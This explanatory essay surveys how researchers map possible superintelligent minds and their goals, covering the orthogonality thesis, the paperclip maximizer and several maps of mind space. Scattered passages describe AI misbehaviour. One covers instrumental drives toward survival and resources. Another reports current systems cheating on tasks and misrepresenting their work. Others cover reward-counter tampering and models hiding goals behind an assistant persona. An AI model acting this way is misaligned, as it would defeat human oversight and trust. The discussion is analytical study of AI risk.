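# The possibility space of superintelligence: how researchers have mapped possible superintelligent agents and their motivations

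## What it means to map possible superintelligences

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in practically every domain of interest, from mathematics and engineering to strategy and persuasion. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to work out in advance what kinds of superintelligence could exist, what they might want, and which kinds people are likely to create. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) asked readers to imagine a space containing every possible mind. Mapping possible superintelligences means describing what lies in that space and which parts of it deserve attention. Bostrom attempted this because anyone who designs a system to achieve some result needs to predict what it will do, and this need grows with the system's power.

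Definitions of superintelligence vary in how much they require. Bostrom, quoted in Rafizadeh's *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, defines it as an intellect far beyond human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a much higher bar by comparing the machine with large organizations of people, such as companies and universities, which can do things that none of their members could do alone. Both definitions require more than artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a system that roughly matches people across most cognitive tasks. Both also concern only performance, so a superintelligence in this sense might or might not be conscious. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini suggest that "supercapability"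 would be a more apt term, because the arguments require only a system that is very good at the tasks that help it gain power.

### Agents, goals and utility

An agent is a system that chooses its actions to bring about some result. Its final goals are what it values for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are what it pursues because they help with something else. Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return. Hardly anyone has a drive to do it, but people file to avoid trouble that would interfere with other things they want. Whether a goal is final or instrumental depends on the agent. Many people seem to value their own survival for its own sake, while a machine could value survival only so that it can keep working. By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing effective means to ends, so an agent that is very good at pursuing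 a pointless goal counts as highly intelligent.

A capable system need not be an agent. According to Bales and colleagues, Joseph Carlsmith argues that goals are so useful for complex real-world work that designers may build them in deliberately, or training may produce them unintentionally. Eric Drexler argues that people can and should build advanced systems without goals. Theorists who map superintelligences mostly assume that Carlsmith is right about at least some future systems.

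Researchers express goals as numbers to reason about them precisely. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An expected utility maximizer is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by the chance that the option leads to that outcome, then adds up the products.

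Suppose an agent cares only about how many paperclips it gets, and someone offers it two gambles. Gamble A gives a 50% chance of 100 paperclips, and otherwise none. Gamble B gives an 80% chance of 50 paperclips, and otherwise none. If the agent's utility is the number of paperclips, A has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 = 50 and B has 0.8 × 50 = 40, so it takes A. A second agent's utility is the square root of the number of paperclips, so each extra paperclip adds a little less than the one before. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 = 5 for A and about 0.8 × 7.07 = 5.66 for B, so it takes B. The agents choose differently even though both want paperclips, hold the same beliefs about the odds and calculate equally well. "It wants paperclips" therefore doesn't fully describe a goal, and a forecast based on it can be wrong even when the description is true.

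The maximizer is an idealization. An agent's choices can fit the model even if nothing inside the agent computes such sums, and real people's choices often don't fit it. The model appeals to theorists because it separates what an agent wants from what it believes.

Present AI systems acquire any goals they have indirectly, through training. Developers first train a large network on text from the internet and on demonstrations by human experts. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeds, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* for mathematics and coding. A scoring rule called the reward function rates each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that it tends to score better next time. Developers write the reward function, but they don't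 write goals into the system, and training it with a reward signal does not settle whether it has goals of its own or what they would be.

### The paperclip maximizer

The standard example of a strange goal is the paperclip maximizer, a superintelligence whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. Bostrom mentions it alongside an AI that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another that calculates digits of pi indefinitely. In his version, the paperclip maximizer's goal covers its whole future light cone, which is every place and time its actions could affect.

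A superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips could understand perfectly well that people find them trivial and still pursue that goal, because doing what people find worthwhile was never its aim. The example challenges the natural assumption that a really intelligent machine would notice how stupid the goal is and give it up. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the more general claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

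Writers also use the paperclip example to show that a silly goal can give a powerful agent reasons to act against people without any malice. Bostrom remarks that human beings might be threats and certainly are physical resources. They might interfere with the machine, and their bodies and their planet contain matter that it could turn into paperclips.

Bostrom says that a simple goal, such as maximizing paperclips, would be easier to give to an AI than a human-like set of values, though he does not predict that anyone will build a paperclip maximizer. Unlike the rest of his argument, this claim depends on how AI is built. In 2012 it was natural to imagine programmers specifying a goal directly. But a goal that can be stated in five words is not necessarily easy to produce by rewarding a network trained on much of the internet.

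### Four questions

Arguments about paperclip maximizers tend to conflate several questions. The first is which agents are possible at all, including whether a mind could combine great scientific ability with indifference to everything except paperclips. The second is what the possible agents would have in common, since agents with quite different final goals may need the same things to achieve them. The third is which agents people are likely to build, given their actual methods, money and intentions. The fourth is whether an agent would keep the goals it started with once it could reflect on them or rewrite itself.

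To show that an agent is possible, in Bostrom's logical sense, it is enough to describe it coherently. To show that it is likely, one also has to say something about the process that would produce it and how often that process would produce this sort of agent rather than another. Bostrom notes in a footnote that although most pairings of intelligence and goal are logically possible, it does not follow that anyone would find it practically easy to give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing.

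Even if every advanced AI system built in the next hundred years turned out to be kind, the orthogonality thesis would be unaffected, because it is about which agents are possible, not which ones people will build.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel observed in 2015, in work that Bales and colleagues discuss, that safety will depend on the specific goals future systems develop, and that human intentions, technical limits and training materials will probably constrain those goals. Bales and colleagues apply this point to the subgoals that different agents might share. A subgoal could be useful for most conceivable final goals but useless for the ones real systems turn out to have. They ask proponents of the abstract arguments, and some critics, to pay more attention to the goals that real systems are likely to have, though they don't dismiss the arguments themselves. They add that anyone who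 thinks those goals will be arbitrary should give clearer reasons.

Bostrom points out that an artificial mind need not share any human drive, and he warns against assuming that it would be benevolent. Rafizadeh starts from nearly the same premise, that a machine need not inherit the motives of a species that evolved under scarcity and competition, but wonders whether the highest intelligence might favour cooperation and kindness. Their shared premise is compatible with both views, so it cannot show which is right. Rafizadeh also cites his impression that the most intelligent people tend to be among the kindest. Even if that is true, it is evidence about humans, and he has just argued that machines need not resemble humans.

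### Three routes to prediction

Although the orthogonality thesis allows superintelligent agents to have a wide range of goals, Bostrom thought that such agents could still be predictable. He described three ways to approach predicting them.

One way to predict an agent's goal is to rely on the competence of its designers. If they can engineer its goal system so that it stably pursues the goal they set, an observer can predict that goal before the agent exists by finding out who will build it and what they want. This method depends on the designers having that ability. Bales and colleagues compare the designer to King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for. Chan and colleagues note that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, which is hard to reconcile with the control this method requires.

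A superintelligence's motives might also be predictable if it inherited them from a human. Bostrom's example is whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular person's brain. Such a mind might keep that person's motives, perhaps even after enhancements had made it superintelligent. He urges caution, since the copying or the later changes could easily corrupt the values. Present AI systems are not brain emulations. They have a looser connection to human minds because they learn from text that people wrote, and how much human motivation they acquire this way is a question about training.

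Predictions based on convergent instrumental reasons require the least knowledge of the agent. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources, serve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An observer who knows almost nothing about an agent's final goals could therefore still predict some of its instrumental ones. These predictions become more reliable as the agent becomes more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is less likely to overlook what would help it. But a superintelligence might acquire resources in ways no human would think of, possibly by exploiting undiscovered physics, so Bostrom claims to predict some of its instrumental goals but not how it would pursue them.

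He wrote of "at least" three routes, and researchers now have another that his list did not include. They can train AI systems and study what goals the systems seem to acquire. The difficulty is that these systems are not the superintelligences researchers want to understand.

### Whether any existing system is superintelligent

There is no general agreement that any existing system is superintelligent. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* described superintelligence as still hypothetical in late November 2026, with no universally agreed threshold for its arrival.

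Some prominent people disagreed. That month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers, and said he had found it with the company's model Claude. On 22 November, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, without naming the model he meant. In a post included in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that no car can yet drive itself under all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. If superintelligence means superiority in practically every domain, pointing to a domain where AI falls short is the right kind of objection,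 whether or not driving is a good example.

Nobody had checked the proof when Giella (2026) reported on it in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. NDTV treats the problem as solved, but Outlook India treats it as unsolved. El Español's *La Superinteligencia se acerca y este experto en IA avisa* (2026) points out that even a confirmed proof would not by itself show general intelligence above the human level. Chan and colleagues had written in September that AI systems could become superhuman in narrow domains, such as mathematics, long before they became superhuman in general. They also mention that GPT-6, an OpenAI model, fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

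MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* describes an executive order of 29 September 2026 that told US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order defined the new term to cover the same systems as the old one, so official US usage doesn't help distinguish superintelligence from other AI.

All the evidence about what superintelligences would want is indirect. Theorists argue about what is conceivable and prove theorems about idealized agents, and experimenters study systems that are superhuman at some things and poor at others. Such evidence can fit several incompatible conclusions, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. Direct evidence may be available soon. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote after the Riemann announcement that superintelligence "is arriving". Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence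 is arriving*, quotes him as saying that models still need "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" before they greatly surpass people in every field. If he is right, researchers could observe superintelligences directly within a few years, but too late to help anyone decide whether to build the first one.

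## Ways of describing the space of possible minds

Mapping Bostrom's imagined space of minds requires deciding what counts as a point and what puts two points close together. Authors have made these choices differently because some wanted to show how little of the space humans occupy, while others wanted to compare existing animals and machines.

### From a dividing line to a space

In his 1984 paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed studying how behaving systems resemble and differ from one another, rather than looking for a line between things with minds and things without them. He also rejected the idea of a smooth scale from mindless to fully minded. Yampolskiy (2014) reports in *The Universe of Minds* that Sloman saw many discontinuities in the space.

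Sloman suggested describing minds as virtual machines, which are defined by the operations they perform, whatever hardware carries them out. The same word processor, for example, can run on two quite different computers. Researchers would survey what various minds can do and ask which virtual machines could explain those abilities. If one animal pounces at once while another waits for a better moment, they might ask what internal machinery makes waiting possible.

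Sloman described minds using a list of contrasts rather than numerical axes. A mind may work serially or in parallel, and it may or may not be able to model other minds. Several of his contrasts concern motivation, such as whether a mind can postpone a goal and whether it has motives about its own motives, like a smoker's wish to stop wanting cigarettes. These describe how a mind handles its goals but don't specify what the goals are, so a conservationist and a property developer could match on every contrast and still want opposite things for the same forest.

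Sloman's later paper *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* distinguishes a mind's niche, meaning the requirements it meets, from the designs that could meet them. Very different designs can suit the same niche. Bats and swallows, for example, both catch insects in flight, so they could be close together on a map of niches but far apart on a map of designs.

### Humans as a small region

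Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, drew the best-known picture of the space. *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* shows all possible minds as a sphere. Humans are a tiny dot inside an ellipse of transhuman minds, which might be much cleverer than humans but would still be recognizably people. A wider region holds posthuman minds, meaning whatever a transhuman might grow into, and the rest of the sphere holds all other minds. The sphere lies within a still larger space of optimization processes. Natural selection is in this larger space but outside the sphere, because it produces intricate designs without having a mind.

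The diagram shows which categories contain which, but it has no axes, and the sizes and positions of its regions are not based on measurements. In an earlier description that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky put humans inside a small circle of all biological life instead of an ellipse of transhumans. Both versions serve his purpose of discouraging people from asking what "AIs" will do as if AIs were a natural class like humans. He suggested that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia, which shares ancestry and some molecular machinery with people.

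Yudkowsky supports the warning with a count. If we consider only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, a claim that all of them do something has about two to the trillionth power opportunities to be false, and a claim that at least one of them does it has as many opportunities to be true. These opportunities aren't probabilities, however. Many strings of bits don't encode a mind, and some generalizations hold for every string that does. Anything that learns, for example, must be able to change internally. So the count doesn't refute every claim about all minds, but it does mean that anyone who makes one needs a reason based on how minds work rather than on imagining oneself in the machine's place.

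In his 2012 paper, Bostrom similarly described human minds as a small, fairly tight cluster, using the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill as an example. Their personalities seem very different to us because we judge by the range of people we know, but their brains had the same layers and the same types of cell. The comparison works well for anatomy but less well for aims, since two generals with nearly identical brains can be trying to destroy each other's armies.

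### Minds as programs

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to define the space of possible minds precisely by treating every mind as software. He argues that if minds are physical processes, a program could in principle accurately simulate any human or animal mind. The space of minds is then the set of programs that would show intelligence when run in a suitable body, real or virtual. Since each program is a string of zeros and ones, which also represents a whole number, every mind has its own number.

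Yampolskiy's argument that there are infinitely many minds starts with a mind that has a favourite number, N. A copy of that mind whose favourite number is N + 1 is a new mind, if a difference in one known fact is enough to make two minds distinct. This step can be repeated forever. The infinity is countable, meaning the minds could be put in a numbered list. He gives another version in which each new mind pauses a nanosecond longer than the last one after every step of its thinking.

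The argument is valid if we accept the premise about single facts, but we can learn very little from it about how varied minds could be. Infinitely many copies of one person, each with a different favourite number, would all fit in Bostrom's tight cluster. The result also concerns abstract programs, whereas a physical mind has limited memory and could not store an arbitrarily large favourite number. Yampolskiy accepts that physics may limit the size of any mind that is actually run.

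Yampolskiy also describes a way to generate every mind, by going through the whole numbers in order and keeping those that encode a mind. Recognizing them is difficult because Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, rules out any general procedure for deciding non-trivial questions about what arbitrary programs do. He suggests putting an arbitrary time limit on the test for whether a number encodes a mind. But if the test works by running the program, any fixed limit would reject all but finitely many of the slow minds from his proof.

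Numerical order isn't a good guide to similarity either, since changing one digit can turn a working program into a useless one. Yampolskiy therefore proposes comparing designs by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. A one followed by a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can generate it, while a million random digits almost certainly can't be produced by a program much shorter than the digits themselves. Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information is needed to specify a design, not how capable the mind is. A short learning rule could produce a very capable mind, and a mind full of random facts could be complex but have little ability. No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody can fully work out how designs would be ordered by it.

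Yampolskiy expects the study of this space to reveal the "inhumanity of most possible minds". With infinitely many possible minds, "most" has no clear meaning without a rule for weighting them.

### Maps with labelled axes

Ivan Havel, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, imagined a space with one axis for every conceivable ability, where a mind's coordinates would show how much of each ability it had. Researchers now build modest versions of this map to evaluate AI. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses 18 dimensions of demand, some for areas of knowledge, and leaves the list open to additions.

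In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Murray Shanahan (2018), a professor of cognitive robotics, uses Sloman's phrase for a space that includes animals, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build. He points out that aspects of consciousness that occur together in humans might occur separately in machines. For example, an AI might be aware of its surroundings but incapable of suffering.

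Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, maps possible minds on two axes, human-likeness and capacity for consciousness. A brick is at the bottom of both. The region of high consciousness and very low human-likeness is empty, and he calls it the "void of inscrutability". Shanahan thinks that placing an utterly strange being there misunderstands the concept of consciousness, because people learn to use words like "conscious" while living alongside one another in a shared world. If an entity's behaviour is so strange that we can't conceive of a way to share a world with it, the word doesn't apply to it, and it belongs at the bottom of the consciousness axis, like the brick, if it belongs on the map at all.

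He places conversational language models at the edge of the void. They use language as people do, but in other ways he considers them more exotic than a bee, an octopus or a cat, which have bodies and share our biological heritage. He means systems like those of early 2024, without extensions such as tool use, so the placement may not apply to newer ones. He also calls the diagram philosophically problematic and says its purpose is rhetorical.

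Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, use axes to compare systems that exist or that people are trying to build. They draw three maps:

- **Cognition without neurons:** the axes are spatial complexity, computational complexity and the role of development. The map includes bacteria, slime moulds and xenobots, which are small living robots made from animal cells.
- **Neural cognition:** the axes are agency, computational complexity and the amount of interaction between agents. It covers animals, insect colonies, robots and AI systems.
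- **Human–AI pairs:** the axes in the text are the AI's cognitive complexity, the degree of human control and the depth of exchange between the two. The diagram's caption lists human cognitive complexity in place of human control.

That substitution would move some pairs a long way. Solé and colleagues describe people who become so attached to a chatbot that they can no longer regulate the relationship, and stress that this can happen to people with high cognitive capacity. Such a person and their chatbot would score low on human control but high on human cognitive complexity.

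On the neural map, artificial systems cluster at high computational complexity and low agency. Agency here means a system's capacity to regulate its dealings with its surroundings so that it continues to exist as an organized whole. Solé and colleagues formalize this with a number V, which measures how far the system is from collapse. They add up V over a period of time and write the expected total as J(π), where π is the system's policy, or rule for choosing actions. Agency is |∂J/∂π|, which is how strongly the expected total responds to a change of policy. A bird that forages badly may starve within days, so its agency is high. A program on a well-maintained server has low agency because it will keep running whatever answers it gives.

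All three maps have large empty regions, which Solé and colleagues attribute to accidents of evolution, physical constraints and the limits of current engineering. An empty region may therefore still be possible to fill. For example, the part of the human–AI map with sophisticated machines and rich conversation was largely empty until language models arrived.

### Types of superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three forms superintelligence could take. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster, so the outside world would seem very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and excels at work that can be split into parts and done in parallel. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice,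 even if it is no faster than they are.

A comment from the same reading group, *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, questions whether quality differs from speed. A person with enough time and paper could do any computation by hand, so perhaps a quality superintelligence is only a very fast human. But a person can follow a program's instructions without understanding what it computes, and working faster wouldn't add that understanding. Speed, collective and quality superintelligence differ at least as designs. None of these forms implies anything about goals, so any of them could have the goal of making paperclips.

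In the same book, Bostrom sorts systems by the job their makers give them. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad and perhaps very long-range objectives. A tool is ordinary software that performs its function without being an agent. These types differ in the scope of a system's aims, and the boundaries between them are blurry. A genie told to eradicate malaria might work for decades and would look much like a sovereign while it did. Bostrom also doubted that tools would be safe just because nobody meant them to be agents, since a powerful enough search for solutions could produce plans that its users never intended.

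In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler questioned whether superintelligence has to be a single agent. He described a large collection of AI services that together could do everything people expect of a superintelligence. Each service would do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a chip, with limited time and resources. Some would develop new services, so AI could improve quickly without any one system having the goal of improving itself.

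How realistic Drexler's picture is depends on how well bounded services can handle long, complicated projects, the kind of work for which Carlsmith expects goals to be useful. The picture also raises a problem for every map of minds, because it is unclear whether a point on the map should stand for one service or the whole collection. A translation service might have no goals beyond the current page, while the collection might steer events in a direction that none of its services represents as a goal.

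### Four minds on two maps

The table places a human, an octopus, a language model and a paperclip maximizer on Shanahan's map and on a simplified neural map that keeps only agency and computational complexity. The scores out of ten are only illustrative, because Shanahan gives no numbers and Solé and colleagues say that their spaces are not metric. The maximizer's scores are based on the assumption that it is so strange that people can't share a world with it, and that it runs on one computer that its makers would like to switch off, so its survival depends on what it does.

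| Mind | Human-likeness | Capacity for consciousness | Agency | Computational complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Octopus | 4 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Language model | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Paperclip maximizer | 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

On Shanahan's axes, the maximizer is closest to the language model, at a straight-line distance of about 3.6, and is 12.7 from the human. On the neural axes, it is closest to the human, at 3.0, and is 8.2 from the language model. The mind closest to the human also changes, from the octopus on Shanahan's axes to the maximizer on the neural axes.

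Changing the units can have the same effect as changing the axes. If we score computational complexity out of 100 instead of 10, multiplying each score by ten, the maximizer's nearest neighbour on the neural map is the language model again. The minds themselves haven't changed, and there is no natural way to convert units of agency into units of computation.

An agent's score also depends on its circumstances. If the maximizer's makers changed their minds and kept thousands of secure backups of it, its choices would make little difference to whether it survived. By the definition of Solé and colleagues, its agency score would then fall to 1, placing it right beside the language model, even though it would want paperclips exactly as much as before.

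Other axes are possible. For example, *machine learning futures 6* (2016) compares how much a mind computes with how much it can communicate. People compute far more than they can communicate, while computers can communicate results about as fast as they produce them. That axis would probably group the two machines together and separate them from the human. So saying that a superintelligence would be "close to" or "far from" human minds means little without saying in what respect.

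### What "alien" can mean

Writers often call AI minds "alien", which can mean several things. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. A mind may have alien capabilities, with strengths so uneven that human performance is a poor standard for measuring them. It may have alien goals or dispositions. For example, the paper discusses the hypothesis that a language model is itself an agent that has inscrutable goals of its own and only plays the role of a friendly assistant. A mind may also produce alien ideas, such as sound scientific hypotheses that no human research community was likely to think of.

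People could still understand all of these in terms they already have. A child can grasp the paperclip maximizer's goal, even though it is about as alien as a goal can be. Pierucci and colleagues consider the stronger possibility that a model might represent and use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations. If M is the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H is the part of M that people can interpret, the xeno-representations are the distinctions in M that are not in H.

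Pierucci and colleagues argue that a network could make many distinctions that human concepts don't capture. A network with N possible internal states allows 2 to the power N ways of dividing those states into two groups. Ten states allow 1,024 divisions, and 300 states allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Human descriptions short enough to be useful can pick out only a tiny fraction of them. But Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all the divisions are arbitrary and play no part in what the network does. Experiments would be needed to determine whether trained models use any distinctions beyond our concepts.

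Experiments so far may be a poor guide, because researchers usually choose a human concept, such as truth or refusal, and then look for it inside the model. Pierucci and colleagues propose starting from internal patterns that recur reliably and affect behaviour when researchers alter them, whether or not anyone can say what the patterns mean. Every map described here uses human concepts as its axes, so if a superintelligence's behaviour depended on a distinction that humans lack, two minds that differed greatly in that respect could occupy the same point on every map.

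### Where motivation appears

Yudkowsky's diagram, Havel's axes of ability, Kolmogorov complexity and Shanahan's two axes contain no information about what a mind wants. Agency, as Solé and colleagues use the term, measures how much a system's choices affect its survival but not whether it wants to survive, so a person who hopes to live can have the same agency as one who hopes to die.

Sloman's contrasts describe motivation, and so does part of Yampolskiy's survey, which distinguishes minds with no final goals, minds whose goals change at random and minds with many goals of different priority. Bostrom's oracles, genies and sovereigns differ in how far their aims extend. All of these schemes classify the form of a mind's goals but not their content, so a machine that makes paperclips and a machine that cures malaria could be classified the same way in every one. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis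 is about the content of goals.

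## The orthogonality thesis: which goals a superintelligence could have

Bostrom stated the thesis in 2012: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal means at right angles. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point represents a logically possible agent. His plainer wording, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, is safer because it doesn't require putting goals in order, and goals such as curing malaria and counting sand have no natural order.

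Bostrom wanted to forecast what powerful systems would do, and a system can be powerful without being wise, so he kept using "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction and planning.

He allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for complicated motives. A motive may also have to be connected to an agent's decision-making before it counts as the agent's own, and this takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. These two limits mostly rule out unintelligent agents with complicated goals, so they hardly restrict a superintelligence. A third exception does restrict one, because a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

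Armstrong is blunter in *General Purpose Intelligence*, where he writes that the thesis "taken literally, is false". He adds further exceptions, such as an agent that wants to prove a mathematical statement which a more intelligent version of itself could never prove, or an agent whose goal is so complicated that it needs twenty years to check what it wants. He therefore defends a restricted thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal of feasible complexity that doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. This still allows impossible goals, such as disproving a basic rule of logic. An agent with that goal would soon realize that it had to show logic to be inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

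### Hume on belief and desire

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. A woman who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. If Hume was right, an agent could know everything about goodness and still have no desire to pursue it. This would answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would learn what is good and therefore want to do it.

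Philosophers still argue about Hume's view, so Bostrom describes three ways in which the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong:

- Beliefs might motivate an agent to some degree, while a strong enough standing desire overrode them.
- An agent might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the particular beliefs that motivate.
- A system might be so alien that it had nothing like human beliefs or desires, and its makers could direct it at any goal.

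Any one of these would be enough, because Bostrom only needs the agents to be possible, but each is an assumption. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Bostrom shows what would follow from such assumptions without showing that they are true. A philosopher could read Bostrom's list and still reasonably think that knowledge of the good would overpower every desire in any mind able to plan well.

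Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, uses Hume differently. He describes a paperclip maximizer that considers only questions of fact, never what it ought to do. It calculates how many paperclips each available action would produce and takes the action with the highest number. If it took a person apart for her atoms, it wouldn't be disagreeing with anyone about the value of human life, because it never calculates anything about value. Yudkowsky concludes that the thesis doesn't require moral relativism, since moral truths could exist even though nobody would learn anything about them by watching this machine.

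### Future Tuesdays

Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose surgery without anaesthetic next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. When Tuesday came, he would mind the pain as much as anyone.

Parfit argues that this preference is irrational. Bostrom doesn't take a side, because his argument only requires that the man could be intelligent in the narrow sense. The man might, for example, be a superb planner who made sure his operation wasn't moved from Tuesday to Wednesday. Bostrom treats morality the same way. Even if there are moral facts that any fully rational being would grasp and obey, an agent might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

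The thesis depends on this narrow definition of intelligence. If intelligence included caring about sensible things, Parfit's man would be unintelligent by definition and the thesis would be false. Yudkowsky replies that redefining the word wouldn't change what any machine can do. A paperclip maximizer that can build Dyson spheres, enormous structures for collecting a star's energy, is just as powerful whether or not philosophers call it intelligent. He is right, but his reply assumes that a real mind can be good at planning without the rest of what people call good sense.

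### Armstrong's route from ideal agents to buildable ones

Armstrong begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI pursues whatever reward signal its designer chooses, about as well as any agent could. Changing the signal therefore changes its goal without making it less capable. No computer could run AIXI, although computable approximations exist.

AIXI also supports the orthogonality thesis less than it seems to, because it shows that an ideal agent could pursue any signal, which isn't quite the same as any goal. Yudkowsky points out that agents of this type care about what comes in through their senses, such as a reward signal, and that it would be hard to redesign one to care about making diamonds in the outside world. If its makers rewarded such an agent for every paperclip, it would pursue the reward, and it might find tampering with the paperclip counter easier than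 making paperclips.

Armstrong then asks which agents could exist in our universe. He imagines a designer with unlimited resources and some goal G, who tries to create a machine that could run in the real world and pursue G effectively. He argues that anyone who denies the thesis must accept three claims he finds extraordinary: that for some G this designer would fail, that a rich human society with a million years to work on the problem would fail too, and that no kind of training or evolution could ever produce such a machine.

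They do sound extraordinary, but the thought experiment doesn't show that the designer would succeed. If no machine could pursue G effectively, even a perfect designer couldn't build one. To refute the thesis, though, a critic would have to find a large class of impossible goals, because "more or less any" allows for exceptions.

Armstrong then turns from which machines could exist to which ones people could build. He thinks that if people can build human-level AI, they can probably give it any goal that some human has had, and humans have included saints, serial killers and "instinctive accountants". To extend the argument beyond human goals, he considers coercion. A man with a gun to his head will work hard at almost any task, and the gun doesn't make him less clever. Armstrong suggests building a similar threat into a single program. A simple component would count paperclips and threaten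 to erase a clever component whose overriding goal was to survive, so the program as a whole would work hard at making paperclips.

The clever component would have an obvious reason to disable the other, so this design might not last. Armstrong expects that a humanlike component would soon adopt the goal as its own, as hostages sometimes come to side with their captors.

His argument about superhuman machines is stronger. It relies on an oracle, a system that only answers questions. Suppose people connect an oracle to a human-level AI that wants paperclips. The AI asks how many paperclips would result if it bought a steel mill or founded a robotics company, and chooses the plan with the highest number. The combined system is a superintelligent paperclip maker, even though the oracle has no interest in paperclips. Anyone who denies the thesis must explain why nobody could build an oracle or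 use one like this. An oracle might have goals of its own and mislead whoever asked, and the AI would have to think of good questions. But there is no obvious reason why these problems would arise when the goal is paperclips and not when it is medicine.

For agents that people could build, Armstrong argues that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on final goals. This is weaker than the restricted thesis, which he doesn't claim to have proved for such agents. He also accepts that his reasoning works better against the idea that all superintelligences would converge on a few goals than against the idea that they couldn't have certain large categories of goals.

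### Making paperclips for pay

Yudkowsky's own argument starts with aliens who offer people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty planning for this. They would estimate how many paperclips each policy would produce and look for policies with high estimates, and they would still take care of needs such as eating. The payment gives them a reason to do these calculations but doesn't make the calculations easier. So, Yudkowsky argues, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same planning.

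His weak conclusion is that an agent with this goal exists somewhere in the space of possible designs. His strong conclusion is that such an agent needn't be complicated, inefficient or damaged, because an agent that really wants a goal faces no difficulty beyond the calculations needed to pursue it. Some goals are still impossible. For example, nobody could make the number of apples on a table both odd and even, however much they were paid.

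The strong conclusion would be false if an agent could keep wanting paperclips only by having a blind spot that kept it from noticing they are pointless, and that blind spot also made it worse at physics. In that case, a superintelligence making paperclips for the aliens' money wouldn't need the blind spot, so it would make more paperclips.

One weakness of the story is that the paid workers are people, who bring their curiosity and fears to the job. Yudkowsky answers that a maximizer could work without being curious. If studying magnetism would eventually lead to more paperclips, a competent maximizer would realize this and study magnetism. Anyone who says it ought to be more curious is proposing a better plan for making paperclips, and a maximizer at least as clever as that person could think of the same plan.

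This argument is convincing when an agent can estimate in advance how valuable a line of research will be. Scientists often can't, and a drive to investigate anyway may take less effort than making the estimate. Even so, a maximizer could adopt curiosity as a habit and drop it if it stopped being useful.

### How strong a claim

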